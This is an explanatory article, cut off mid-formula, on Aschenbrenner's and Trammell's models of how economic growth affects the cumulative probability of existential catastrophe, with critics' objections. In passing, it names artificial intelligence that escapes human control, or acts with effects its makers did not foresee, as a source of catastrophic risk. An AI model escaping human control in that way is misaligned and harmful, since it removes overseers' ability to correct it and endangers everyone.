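# The existential risk Kuznets curve in Aschenbrenner's "Existential Risk and Growth"

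## The question and Aschenbrenner's first model

The existential risk Kuznets curve is the hypothesis that the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, first rises as a society grows richer and then falls. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, proposed it in 2019 to address whether people who care above all about humanity's survival should want less growth, even if that means lower living standards. They seem to have a reason to, because the technological progress behind growth has produced nuclear weapons and may yet produce engineered pandemics or artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Aschenbrenner's *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* argues instead that stagnation is the dangerous course, because a society that stops growing keeps the dangers it already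 has. Economists still discuss the question, and a lecture that the Australian Treasury (2026) put online in May 2026 has a section on economic growth and existential risk.

The four versions of *Existential Risk and Growth* do not all use the same model. Aschenbrenner set out the first model in a draft dated 2 September 2019. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, issued the next version as its Working Paper 6-2020. Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist who had mentored the original project, then joined as first author of Working Paper 13-2024, which uses a new model. The latest revision, also by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, appeared at Stanford on 23 December 2025.

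### Hazard rate, cumulative risk and survival

The argument depends on the difference between the risk in one year and the risk over all time. The hazard rate is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time, or the area under its curve. The probability that humanity never destroys itself is e raised to the power of minus the cumulative risk.

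Suppose the hazard rate is constant at 0.1% a year. Over a century, the cumulative risk is 0.1, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. Over a thousand years, the cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. Over ten thousand years, the chance is about one in 22,000. Any constant hazard rate above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually. Now suppose the rate starts at 0.1% but halves every century. The cumulative risk over all future years is then only 0.14, and humanity has an 87% chance of never destroying itself. But the rate must fall fast enough. If it falls only in inverse proportion to time, the cumulative risk is still infinite, and catastrophe is still certain.

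This arithmetic explains why Aschenbrenner does not regard an end to growth as safe. In his model, stopping growth would freeze the hazard rate at its present level, and a catastrophe would eventually follow. The arithmetic also shows why it matters whether humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "time of perils", a temporary period of unusually high existential risk that ends if humanity survives it. If the present danger never passes, the long-run chance of survival is zero whatever anyone does now, so reducing the area under the curve permanently improves the odds only if the danger is temporary.

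### Why richer people buy more safety

The reason to expect the danger to pass comes from research on pollution. According to the environmental Kuznets curve, pollution rises early in economic development and falls later. The curve is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who had proposed the same shape for income inequality. Nancy Stokey's 1998 model gives the standard explanation. As people grow richer, an additional purchase matters less to them, but clean air matters as much as before, so they give up more consumption to get it. Pollution grows with the economy until the effort to reduce it overtakes the growth. Aschenbrenner applies this reasoning to survival instead of clean air, though he grants that pollution lowers welfare by degrees while an existential catastrophe ends it.

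How fast extra consumption loses its value is measurable, and economists write it as γ (gamma). Doubling a person's consumption divides the value of one more dollar by 2 if γ is 1, by about 2.8 if γ is 1.5, and by 4 if γ is 2. The value 1 is a dividing line. Aschenbrenner defines the relative value of life as the value of a year of life, in money, divided by a year's consumption. With consumption c and a constant ū for the worth of being alive, this ratio is

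ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1)

when γ is above 1, and it then grows without limit as people get richer. With γ below 1 it levels off.

At the draft's starting point, a person consumes $20,000 a year and values a year of life at $80,000, a ratio of 4. With γ at 1.5, doubling consumption to $40,000 raises the ratio to about 6.5, so a year of life is now worth about $260,000, more than triple the original value. Robert Hall and Charles Jones made this point about health spending in 2007: as consumption rises, additional days of life become a better purchase than more consumption on any given day. In 2016, Jones showed that, for the same reason, a society may choose slower growth than it could achieve.

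None of this requires people to care much about distant generations. The discount rate is how quickly a decision-maker gives less weight to later welfare. At 2% a year, welfare a century from now counts for about 14% of the same welfare today. Aschenbrenner cites estimates of 2% to 5% from financial data on consumer behavior. At any of these discount rates, the relative value of life rises with income, so even an impatient public wants more protection as it grows richer.

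### Two sectors and one hazard rate

In the 2019 draft everyone is either a worker or a scientist, and works for either a consumption sector or a safety sector. Workers produce goods. Scientists produce ideas that make the workers in their sector more productive. Safety goods cover anything that lowers the risk of catastrophe, from pollution control to non-proliferation treaties to laboratory precautions against the escape of a pathogen. A planner, an imagined single decision-maker who maximises discounted welfare, decides at every moment how many people do research and how to split both the scientists and the workers between the sectors. The hazard rate then follows from what the sectors produce:

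hazard rate = constant × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here C is total consumption and H is total safety output. Producing 1% more consumption raises the hazard rate by about ε percent, and producing 1% more safety lowers it by about β percent. If both grow in the same proportion, the change in the hazard rate depends on ε − β, which Aschenbrenner calls the scale effect. He later sets ε to 0.4 and β to 0.3. With those values, doubling both consumption and safety output raises the hazard rate by 7%, and multiplying both by ten raises it by 26%.

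Aschenbrenner deliberately uses totals instead of amounts per person, unlike Jones, whose 2016 model concerned the mortality of individuals. The danger of climate change depends on the world's total emissions, and the danger of nuclear winter depends on the total number of warheads. Population growth can therefore change the hazard rate even if each person lives exactly as before. Doubling the population would double both dangerous activities and protection, and the hazard rate would rise if ε exceeded β. Earlier work on catastrophes, including that of Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, had assumed that a fixed percentage of consumption always suffices to avert a given catastrophe, which in Aschenbrenner's terms amounts to setting ε equal to β.

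The planner moves workers into safety until one more worker there adds no more to welfare than one more in consumption. The benefit of moving them depends on the hazard rate multiplied by the value of life, after discounting, so the planner assigns more workers to safety as danger or wealth rises. The planner also counts the risk that each consumption good creates against its benefits, and so moves still more workers out of consumption than in Jones's model. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that real governments probably spend less on safety than this planner would, since protection against existential risk benefits every country whether or not it pays.

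Growth can strengthen the demand for safety, but philosophers concerned with the long-term future usually try to do so by persuading people to discount it less. Aschenbrenner compares the two approaches. Halving the discount rate roughly doubles concern for safety, while doubling consumption multiplies it by about 2^(γ−1). Doubling everyone's consumption therefore does about as much as cutting the discount rate from 2% to 1% if γ = 2, to 0.25% if γ = 4, and to only 1.87% if γ = 1.1. These approximations apply to people who are already fairly well off, and doubling consumption raises concern for safety more among the poor. Even so, consumption takes about 70 years to double at 1% growth, and if γ is close to 1, a slight increase in patience would have the same effect.

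### When survival is possible

Whether the planner can save humanity depends on how ε compares with β. If ε is smaller, growth drives the hazard rate exponentially toward zero even if society always devotes the same share of its people to safety. If ε and β are equal, a fixed share only holds the hazard rate constant, so catastrophe eventually occurs. But a planner with γ above 1 keeps raising the share, which lowers the hazard rate.

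If ε is moderately larger than β, keeping a fixed share of workers and scientists in safety work leads to disaster, because the hazard rate rises without limit as the economy grows. The existential risk Kuznets curve occurs in this case. With γ above 1, the planner moves people into safety work fast enough to stop the rise and then reverse it. The share of workers and scientists serving consumption falls toward zero, but consumption per person keeps rising because the remaining workers' productivity grows faster than their share shrinks. The hazard rate eventually declines exponentially, and humanity has some chance of lasting survival. With γ at or below 1, people move into safety work too slowly, and humanity has no chance of lasting survival.

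There is also a gap between ε and β that no policy can overcome. Its size depends on the returns to research, which Aschenbrenner writes as αλ/(1−φ). The letter α stands for how much new ideas raise output per worker, λ for how much additional scientists add to the flow of ideas, and φ for how much existing ideas help in finding the next ones. Together they give the long-run growth in output per person that results from each 1% of population growth. Imagine that nearly everyone works on safety and that consumption per person stands still. If the population grows at rate n, the larger scale of the economy pushes the hazard rate up by (ε − β) × n a year, while better safety technology pulls it down by β × αλ/(1−φ) × n. Catastrophe is certain if the push is stronger than the pull, that is, if

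(ε − β)/β > αλ/(1−φ).

Ending population growth would not help, because new ideas in this model ultimately depend on a growing number of scientists. Without that growth, safety technology would stall and the hazard rate would stay the same. Reducing consumption year after year could contain the risk, but life would eventually become worse than death. The abstract of the 2019 draft ends with a warning that catastrophe may be unavoidable, which the abstract of the 2020 working paper omits.

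Small differences in the model's parameters can determine whether humanity survives. The draft cites a range of 0.5 to 2 for the returns to research. The table shows the draft's conditions across that range, with β at 0.3, γ at 1.5 and population growth at 1% a year.

| Returns to research | Catastrophe is certain if ε exceeds | Eventual yearly fall in the hazard rate if ε is 0.4 | Years for the hazard rate to halve |
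|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.03% | about 2,500 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.11% | about 620 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.28% | about 250 |

At the bottom of the range, raising ε from 0.4 to just over 0.45 makes an otherwise avoidable catastrophe inevitable. Aschenbrenner thinks this end of the range may be more realistic, because a 2017 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found sharply diminishing returns to research across many sectors.

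### How much evidence there is

The evidence on γ is fairly good. Most studies of asset prices, labour supply and the timing of consumption put it above 1, although they measure how people treat ordinary risks, not how a society treats the risk of its own extinction. The draft's only evidence on ε and β is an inference from broad trends. World output has grown many times over in the past century, and the technological risk to civilisation arguably has too. Spending on safety has probably not fallen as a share of output, since almost nobody worked on such risks a century or two ago. If these trends are right, the model's formula for the hazard rate implies that ε exceeds β.

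Each step is weak. For the rise in risk, Aschenbrenner relies on general history and on the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' symbolic estimate of how close humanity is to destroying itself. He found no good data on safety spending. The inference also implies a larger gap between ε and β than he needs. If output, safety spending and the hazard rate each grew tenfold, ε would have to exceed β by 1, compared with 0.1 in the simulation. With β at 0.3, ε would be 1.3, which is above even the highest limit in the table. If safety spending grew faster than output, as he suggests in the draft, the gap would have to be wider still. A larger β could bring the world back within the survivable range, but the draft has no measurement of β either.

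Aschenbrenner admits that the doomed case is "surprisingly possible". He concentrates on a moderate gap partly because he thinks it is the most likely case, and partly because no action could change the outcome in a doomed world. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the online discussion of the draft, he repeats that a moderate gap is the case to study, since growth is plainly good when ε is below β and catastrophe is inevitable when ε is far above it. This is a sensible way to decide where effort might help, but it has no bearing on how probable a moderate gap is, so the simulation's survival figures hold only if humanity is able to save itself.

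### Faster growth in the simulation

In the 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner simulates the path from a poor past to a rich future, with γ at 1.5, ε at 0.4, β at 0.3, a discount rate of 2% and population growth of 1% a year. He chose the remaining parameters so that one point on the path resembles the present. At that point, a year of life is worth four times annual consumption, consumption per person grows by about 1% a year, about 95% of workers are in the consumption sector, and the annual hazard rate is about 0.1%, a common benchmark in the economics of climate change. He describes the exercise as an illustration, not a formal calibration.

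The hazard rate starts low, is still rising when it passes today's level, and begins to fall only centuries later. Workers move into safety first and scientists much later. Humanity's chance of never destroying itself, from the present onward, is 19.3%, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.65. That chance depends heavily on the hazard rate assumed for today. If the whole curve were half as high, the chance of survival would be about 44%.

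To see what faster growth does, Aschenbrenner raises population growth from 1% to 2% for 30 years around the present, then returns it to 1%. This leaves the population permanently about a third larger than it would have been. He expects similar results from other lasting boosts to the economy, such as better education, freer trade or more research. At first the hazard rate climbs faster. But people also become richer sooner, so they value life more highly and shift resources to safety sooner, and the hazard rate peaks earlier. *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, singled out this reasoning when it recommended Aschenbrenner's popular essay.

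The total area under the curve, which is the cumulative risk, shrinks by about 0.075, equal to 75 years of risk at today's hazard rate. This raises the chance of survival from 19.3% to 20.8%. Yet for hundreds of years, an observer with perfect data would conclude that faster growth had made the world more dangerous. Aschenbrenner accepts that this makes the prediction very hard to test, because a few centuries of data from around the present would show only rising risk, just as they would if the curve never turned down.

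The gain disappears if the boost does not last. In another run, population growth is 2% for 40 years and then zero for 40 years, so the population ends up where it would have been anyway. The hazard rate rises above its old path during the boom and then rejoins it. Since people are no richer afterwards than they would have been, they do not turn to safety any sooner, and the chance of survival falls by about 0.17 percentage points. In a slump followed by a full recovery, the hazard rate dips for some decades and then returns to its old path, so humanity is slightly more likely to survive.

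## The revised model with Trammell

In the first model, a lasting boost to the economy improves the odds of survival, but a temporary one does not. In the version dated 7 December 2024, Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that this result requires almost no economic assumptions. They start from a world with no safety policy, where the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. They then add a planner, and after that, dangers that come from developing technology rather than possessing it.

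### Faster passage through the same dangers

Let A stand for the level of technology, and suppose that each level has its own hazard rate. The rate reflects a balance between dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as rapid vaccine development. Technology passes through every level once and in order, so adding up the risk year by year gives the same total as adding it up level by level:

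cumulative risk = ∫ hazard(A at time t) dt = ∫ hazard(A) × (1 / speed at A) dA

Speed here is the amount by which technology rises per year, so 1 divided by speed is the time society spends at each level. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year over some range of technology levels. Crossing that range in 50 years adds 0.05 to cumulative risk, while crossing it in 25 years adds 0.025. Later levels add the same risk as they would have without the acceleration, only sooner. An acceleration therefore lowers cumulative risk whenever that risk is finite. If it is infinite, a temporary acceleration subtracts only a finite amount, and catastrophe remains certain.

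A permanent acceleration can do more, because it can make long-term survival possible. Suppose the hazard rate is inversely proportional to A. Catastrophe is then certain if A grows in proportion to time, because the hazard rate falls too slowly. If A grows with the square of time, cumulative risk is finite and humanity has a chance of surviving.

As in the first model, speeding up technology can raise the hazard rate at first. In slides for an economics conference in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down. This reverses the usual view, in which concern for the distant future is the reason to go slowly.

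Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain, as it did in the first model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate might well be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation of the twentieth century again. After enough repetitions, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

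The mathematics is hard to fault if the hazard rate depends on the technology level alone. But it gives no reason to think that safe technology levels lie ahead, so a pessimist could accept all of it and still conclude that humanity is doomed however fast technology advances. It also applies only if acceleration brings forward everything relevant to risk by the same amount.

### A planner who can give up consumption

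To explain why later levels might be safe, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner. A now stands for the most that society could consume, and it grows at a constant rate g whatever the planner does. The planner chooses the fraction x that people actually consume, so consumption C equals A × x. Society gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning dangerous ways of producing goods. This one choice replaces the separate safety sector of the first model, along with its workers and scientists. The hazard rate is

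hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

In this model, a 1% advance in technology raises the hazard rate by about α percent if x stays the same, and a 1% cut in x lowers it by about β percent. Both symbols had different meanings in the first model.

Setting α above zero means that technology makes the world more dangerous unless policy changes. Humanity can still be saved because β exceeds α. Since x equals C/A, the hazard rate can also be written as a constant × A^(α−β) × C^β, which falls as technology advances if consumption stays constant. Society can then become safer by spending only its new wealth on safety, without cutting consumption. If β were no larger than α, only a fall in consumption toward zero could save humanity, and Aschenbrenner and Trammell count that as the destruction of civilisation too. In the first model, quickly diminishing returns to research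 could also doom humanity. The revised model removes that danger by assuming that technology grows.

The last condition, β > 1, means that safety measures have diminishing returns. As evidence, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending would cut the risk of catastrophe over the next decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. That is a 5% reduction in risk for about 0.06% of world consumption, which implies a β of at least 86. They conclude only that β exceeds 1, and use a value of 2 in their simulation. This caution is reasonable, since an estimate for the cheapest measures is weak evidence of how well more expensive ones would work.

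### Why safety comes late and depends on γ

As in the first model, the case for safety strengthens as people grow richer. Early on, when people are poor and the hazard rate is low, giving up even a little consumption for safety is not worthwhile, so x stays at 1 and the hazard rate rises by α × g a year. The planner begins to lower x once the welfare people would lose by consuming 1% less equals the welfare they would expect to gain from the lower hazard rate.

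From then on the planner keeps the loss and the gain equal, so whether humanity can survive depends on γ. With γ above 1, an extra 1% of consumption matters less as people grow richer, while the value of the future approaches a ceiling. The loss and the gain can then stay equal only if the hazard rate falls toward zero. It falls exponentially, which keeps cumulative risk finite. With γ equal to 1, an extra 1% of consumption is always worth the same, and the hazard rate falls only in inverse proportion to time, which is too slow to keep cumulative risk finite. With γ below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant above zero.

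Catastrophe is therefore certain if γ is 1 or less, but its timing can vary. With γ below 1, a society that stagnates at a low level of technology may face a tiny hazard rate and last for a very long time. Fast growth would bring it to the higher, permanent hazard rate sooner, shortening its life expectancy.

### The December 2024 simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5, α at 1, β at 2, and both technology growth and the discount rate at 2% a year. For γ above 1, the long-run rates of change are

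growth of consumption = g × (β − α) / (β + γ − 1)

fall in the hazard rate = g × (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1)

With these values, consumption eventually grows by 0.8% a year and the hazard rate falls by 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years. The fraction x falls by 1.2% a year, so safety absorbs more than half of the growth that technology makes possible.

The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and its 75th year represents the present. At that point, as in the first model, a year of life is worth four times annual consumption and the hazard rate is about 0.1%. The hazard rate keeps rising by 2% a year for about 25 years, reaches roughly 0.18%, and then declines. From the present onward, humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43. Only about 0.03 of that comes before the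 peak. The rest, more than nine-tenths of the total, comes during the long decline, when society is already making sacrifices for safety.

The chance is higher than the 19.3% in the first model, but the increase doesn't show that the world is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly so that the hazard rate would start to fall after about 100 years and the curve would be easy to see in a chart. In the first model, the peak was still centuries away.

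To measure the effect of speed, they suppose that technology jumps ahead today by ten years' worth of growth, or about 22%. The hazard rate immediately rises from 0.1% to about 0.12%. But society skips the next ten years of the old hazard curve, which lowers cumulative risk by about 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A boost that later reverses, however, raises cumulative risk if it comes before the planner has begun to lower x and reduces it if it comes afterwards.

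A gradual acceleration can have a further benefit over an instant leap, because the planner may lower x before the extra wealth arrives. If people expect faster growth, they expect a better future, and a better future is worth more protection now.

Slow growth can be as fatal as no growth. If technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, humanity would have a chance of surviving only if that power were above 5, given the simulation's parameters. If technology rose by the same amount every year, the power would be only 1, and catastrophe would be certain even though people kept getting richer.

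Aschenbrenner and Trammell also describe the effects of growth and patience as comparable in scale, but at the simulation's parameters, patience has the larger effect in the long run. Permanently doubling the level of technology would eventually make the hazard rate 13% lower than it would otherwise have been, while halving the discount rate would make it 43% lower. Growth would have the larger effect only if γ were above 3.

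### Other forms of the hazard rate

In the basic version, the hazard rate rises only while society makes no sacrifices for safety. This fits the past century badly, because danger and safety efforts probably grew together. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner correct this by assuming that the very first safety measures are extremely effective. The planner then starts lowering x while the hazard rate is still rising, and the long-run rates of change are the same as in the basic version.

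Another variant describes safety as a series of backups. Each unit of consumption could set off a catastrophe, but only if all of its safeguards fail, and the failures are independent. Each additional safeguard per unit therefore cuts the risk by the same proportion. With γ at 1.5 and growth at 2%, the hazard rate eventually falls by 1% a year instead of 0.4%, and society doesn't need to give up consumption nearly as fast to achieve this.

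Aschenbrenner and Trammell prove more generally that, for a wide class of hazard functions, faster technological development never raises cumulative risk from the technologies society already has, provided that γ is above 1 and policy is optimal. The finding that humanity may survive holds less generally. If the hazard rate is proportional to A × x, for example, humanity has no chance of surviving at any speed of development. For some other hazard functions, the planner would cap consumption even as technology continued to advance.

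### Danger from the act of discovery

Everything so far concerns state risk, which comes from existing technologies and builds up for as long as society stays at that level of technology. Transition risk comes from developing or introducing new technology. An experiment at a virology laboratory might release a pathogen, or a new AI might have immediate effects that its makers did not foresee. If all risk were transition risk, stopping technological development would be perfectly safe, because nobody would run any more experiments. But if technology is going to advance anyway, it is less obvious whether the experiments should happen quickly or slowly.

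Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a factor for speed to the hazard rate:

hazard rate = constant × A^α × (yearly rise in A)^ζ × x^β

Suppose society moves through some range of technology twice as fast and leaves x unchanged. The yearly hazard is multiplied by 2^ζ (ζ is zeta), but the period lasts half as long, so the cumulative risk over that range is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). Acceleration therefore lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. Jones's models of AI risk assume that ζ is exactly 1. In that case, each experiment is equally dangerous however many others are under way, so speed does not affect cumulative risk.

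A planner who is already sacrificing consumption responds to a faster pace by sacrificing more. This raises the threshold for ζ from 1 to 1 + β/(γ−1), which is 5 when γ = 1.5 and β = 2. The table shows, for those values, how briefly doubling the speed changes the risk incurred in crossing a short stretch of technology.

| ζ | Risk multiplied by, without policy | Risk multiplied by, with mitigation under way |
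|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 16 | 1 |

The difference is large partly because one safety effort in this model protects against every experiment in progress. If society must halve its consumption to make an experiment acceptably safe, it has to do so twice for two experiments in a row but only once for two at the same time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this assumption is realistic for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which helps equally however many laboratories are operating. It is unrealistic for protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself. They acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the savings, and they do not present it as a thorough study of transition risk.

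A high γ helps humanity survive in the rest of the model, but here it weakens the case for acceleration. With β at 2, raising γ from 1.5 to 3 lowers the threshold from 5 to 2. When γ is high, even a small cut in consumption is painful, so the planner does not tighten safety policy much in response to acceleration.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell still expect acceleration to reduce transition risk once mitigation has begun. They show that ζ must lie below the threshold if γ is at most 2, α is at least −1 and society can become safer without cutting consumption. Standard estimates support the condition on γ, but they offer no comparable evidence on α. However, in the basic simulation, the planner does not start to sacrifice consumption for about 25 years, and the threshold remains 1 until then.

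### The growth rate that minimises risk

In the abstract of their 2024 working paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe how an acceleration affects risk. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, they focus on the growth rate at which cumulative risk is lowest, which they conclude is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth raises both consumption and the chance of survival, so society does not have to choose between them.

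The safest growth rate may still be finite, according to a passage from the new version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers. Faster growth reduces state risk, but it increases transition risk if doubling the rate of experimentation more than doubles the hazard rate. Beyond some speed, the extra transition risk can outweigh the reduction in state risk. As long as there is any state risk, though, the safest growth rate stays above zero, because a society that barely grows is exposed to existing dangers for an almost unlimited time.

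A toy calculation, separate from the paper's models, illustrates the balance between state risk and transition risk. Suppose technology must advance by a fixed proportion before humanity is safe. Until then, the yearly hazard is s + k × g², where s is the state hazard, g is the growth rate and k × g² is the transition hazard. The time needed is proportional to 1/g, so cumulative risk is proportional to s/g + k × g, which is lowest when g = √(s/k).

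If the state and transition hazards are equal at 2% growth, 2% is the safest growth rate. If the transition hazard is nine times the state hazard at 2% growth, the safest rate is 0.67%. The table shows the second case, with a state hazard of 0.01% a year and a transition hazard of 0.09% a year at 2% growth, on the assumption that humanity is safe once technology has doubled.

| Growth rate | Yearly hazard | Years for technology to double | Cumulative risk |
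|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.010% | 693 | 0.071 |
| 0.67% | 0.020% | 104 | 0.021 |
| 2% | 0.10% | 35 | 0.035 |
| 6% | 0.82% | 12 | 0.095 |

Slowing growth from 2% to 0.67% cuts cumulative risk by 40%, but slowing it to 0.1% doubles the risk. If the hazards were reversed, so that the state hazard was nine times the transition hazard at 2% growth, the safest rate would be 6%. The safest rate would be zero only if there were no state hazard.

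## Objections to the assumptions, and the replies

Critics of the existential risk Kuznets curve accept most of the mathematics but dispute its assumptions. They doubt that spending on safety can keep society safe as technology advances, and that real governments behave anything like the model's social planner.

### Buying safety by giving up consumption

The most detailed criticism came from Thorstad (2022), a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute, which also issued the working papers on the curve. His paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, asked what people must believe if they think both that existential risk is high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. His simplest model gives every century the same value and the same risk. Halving this century's risk is then worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2%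 to 1%. A higher risk means there is more to prevent now, but also that humanity probably has fewer centuries ahead to save.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% a century during a time of perils and 0.1% a century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries of human life if the perils last two centuries, 2.8 if they last ten, and 0.1 if they last fifty. The length matters because humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two such centuries but only an 11% chance of surviving ten. The 65% chance of survival in the 2024 simulation matches about two perilous centuries, and the 19.3% in the 2019 draft matches a little more than seven. A Kuznets curve like the one in the 2024 simulation would therefore have the short time of perils that pessimists need.

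In the journal version, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad ranks the Kuznets curve among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that it succeeds. In Aschenbrenner's first model, consumption drives risk. That fits climate change, where the damage comes from burning fuel, but most pessimists worry more about engineered pathogens and uncontrolled AI, which become more dangerous as technical knowledge grows. Technology cannot simply replace consumption in the formula, because it is an input to both the consumption and safety sectors, so proofs about consumption may not carry over.

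Safety research can also create dangers. With today's technology, extra workers could stockpile food against an asteroid impact, but they could not stop a large asteroid. That would require deflection technology, which the philosopher Toby Ord thinks it would be a mistake to develop because someone could also use it to steer an asteroid toward Earth.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that the revised model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. They are right on the narrow point, because the hazard rate in that model depends directly on technology and rises as technology advances if people keep consuming the same share of what they could. The model also covers dangers that society can control only by leaving a technology unused, since a ban counts as consumption given up.

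The asteroid example and Thorstad's objection still give reason to doubt the revised model's condition that β > α. Humanity survives in the model only if this condition holds, meaning that society can always lower the hazard rate by devoting all its new wealth to safety. The evidence about β comes from Shulman and Thornley's estimate, which concerns the first 0.06% of consumption, but long-run survival depends on what happens when society has given up almost everything it could consume. In the 2024 simulation, the planner gives up about 70% of potential consumption within a century of starting to make sacrifices. Nobody knows how well sacrifices on that scale would protect against a pathogen that a small group could make from published instructions.

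A related dispute is about how dangerous the world would be if technology stopped advancing. In the online discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, Issa Rice started from Ord's estimate of a 19% chance of man-made existential catastrophe within a century. Rice thought halting growth immediately would reduce this to 0.3–4%, mainly by preventing the development of dangerous AI. Trammell answered that most of Ord's 19% comes from developments later in the century. He supposed that the present hazard rate is 1% a century, mostly from existing nuclear weapons and climate instability, and that a halt would lower it only to 0.8%.

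These answers are compatible, because Rice compared two whole centuries and Trammell compared hazard rates at the present moment. At 0.8% a century, a stagnant world would take about 2,600 years to accumulate as much risk as Ord expects in the next hundred. Growth still gives better odds of long-run survival if the danger fades afterwards, but stagnation would be safer for a very long time. Trammell's illustrative 1% a century is only about a tenth of the present hazard rate in the two simulations.

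### Governments in place of the planner

Carl Shulman objected that Aschenbrenner's draft assumes away "approximately all of the problem", because even if society can buy safety, no single planner exists to buy it. A planner acting for all of humanity would own no nuclear weapons and spend nothing on fighting nuclear wars. After the earlier SARS outbreak, such a planner would have invested enough in surveillance and protective equipment to stop COVID-19. Real countries compete, and even the largest contains only a fraction of the people who would benefit from its precautions. Politicians also care about their terms of office. Shulman argued that if governments solved these problems, the world could have very low risk and high consumption together. Otherwise, fear of falling behind a rival can drive dangerous spending at any level of wealth.

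Aschenbrenner's planner is less idealised than it may seem. In the 2019 draft, society allocates its resources impatiently, so the planner represents the best policy that a public with ordinary concern for the future would support. In the online discussion, Trammell called this a "global impatient optimum" and proposed comparing it with what separate countries would choose. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, asked whether the world might be so far from the optimum that investing in safety would do much more good than speeding up growth. Aschenbrenner agreed that this could well be true. He added that a richer society would spend more on safety forever, whereas a burst of safety spending might help only briefly unless it paid for research.

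Impatience is only one reason governments neglect existential risk. As Thorstad points out, the planner faces no short election cycles, has no cognitive biases, and is not tempted to leave the cost to other countries.

The revised model's formulas give a rough estimate of how much that last temptation could matter. Suppose the world consists of 20 equal countries, and each counts only the benefits to its own people, so it values safety at a twentieth of its worth to the world. With the parameters of the 2024 simulation, the hazard rate peaks about 110 years later than under the planner, at roughly 1.7% a year instead of 0.18%. Humanity's chance of survival from the present onward falls from 65% to about 2%.

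Faster growth would still help in this divided world. Each country continues to spend more on safety as it becomes richer, so the hazard rate eventually falls, and faster growth makes it fall sooner. Underspending on safety by a constant factor makes survival much less likely but doesn't reverse the effect of growth.

Shulman's objection about rivalry is more serious. Suppose arms races add a hazard of 0.01% a year that wealth never reduces. The chance of surviving that hazard alone falls to 37% after 10,000 years and eventually toward zero, however fast the economy grows. If richer countries also build more dangerous weapons, growth shortens the time humanity has left. The Kuznets curve requires competition between states to become less dangerous as they grow richer, and neither model contains a reason why it would.

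In the revised paper, Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result. They argue that slowing technology reduces cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasts long enough to outweigh the safety that greater wealth would have brought.

There is good evidence that the failure is severe. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even by the standards of ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with a conventional discount rate and no special concern for distant generations. Their $400 billion programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which in a world of 8 billion people saves 8 million lives in expectation, at $50,000 each. World consumption is about $9,000 per person. If a year of life is worth four times annual consumption, as in the simulation, the programme is worth its cost if each person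 saved lives another year and a half. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, similarly concludes that even selfish people should want more spending on AI safety.

Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world actually spent only about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or 0.00014% of world consumption. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost 400 times as much per year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider Ord's figure a great underestimate for their purposes, because it leaves out the consumption that people forgo because of regulation and many government measures that also guard against smaller disasters. They also note that 300 years ago people had hardly any concept of a man-made existential catastrophe, so spending has risen from practically nothing.

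Low spending on safety does not by itself prove that governments are failing, because the planner in the basic simulation spends nothing today. But that result depends on setting β at 2. If the first safety measures are as effective as Shulman and Thornley think, with a β of at least 86, their benefit at the simulation's present date is nearly 20 times their cost. A planner who knew this would already be spending much more.

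It is harder to judge whether the failure will last. The argument for growth depends on governments eventually responding properly to risk, which their present neglect does not rule out. Rich countries did clean up much of their local pollution, which is somewhat encouraging. But voters can see and smell local pollution, and they benefit directly when their own government reduces it. Existential risk is more like climate change, because the benefits of prevention go to the whole world.

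### Dangers that arrive before protections

In the basic argument for acceleration, everything that affects risk moves faster by the same amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner construct a counterexample themselves to show what happens otherwise. Let technology A grow as (1 + t)^k, where a higher k means faster growth, and let protections improve on a fixed schedule that faster growth does not affect:

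hazard rate = A × (1 + t)^(−2) = (1 + t)^(k−2)

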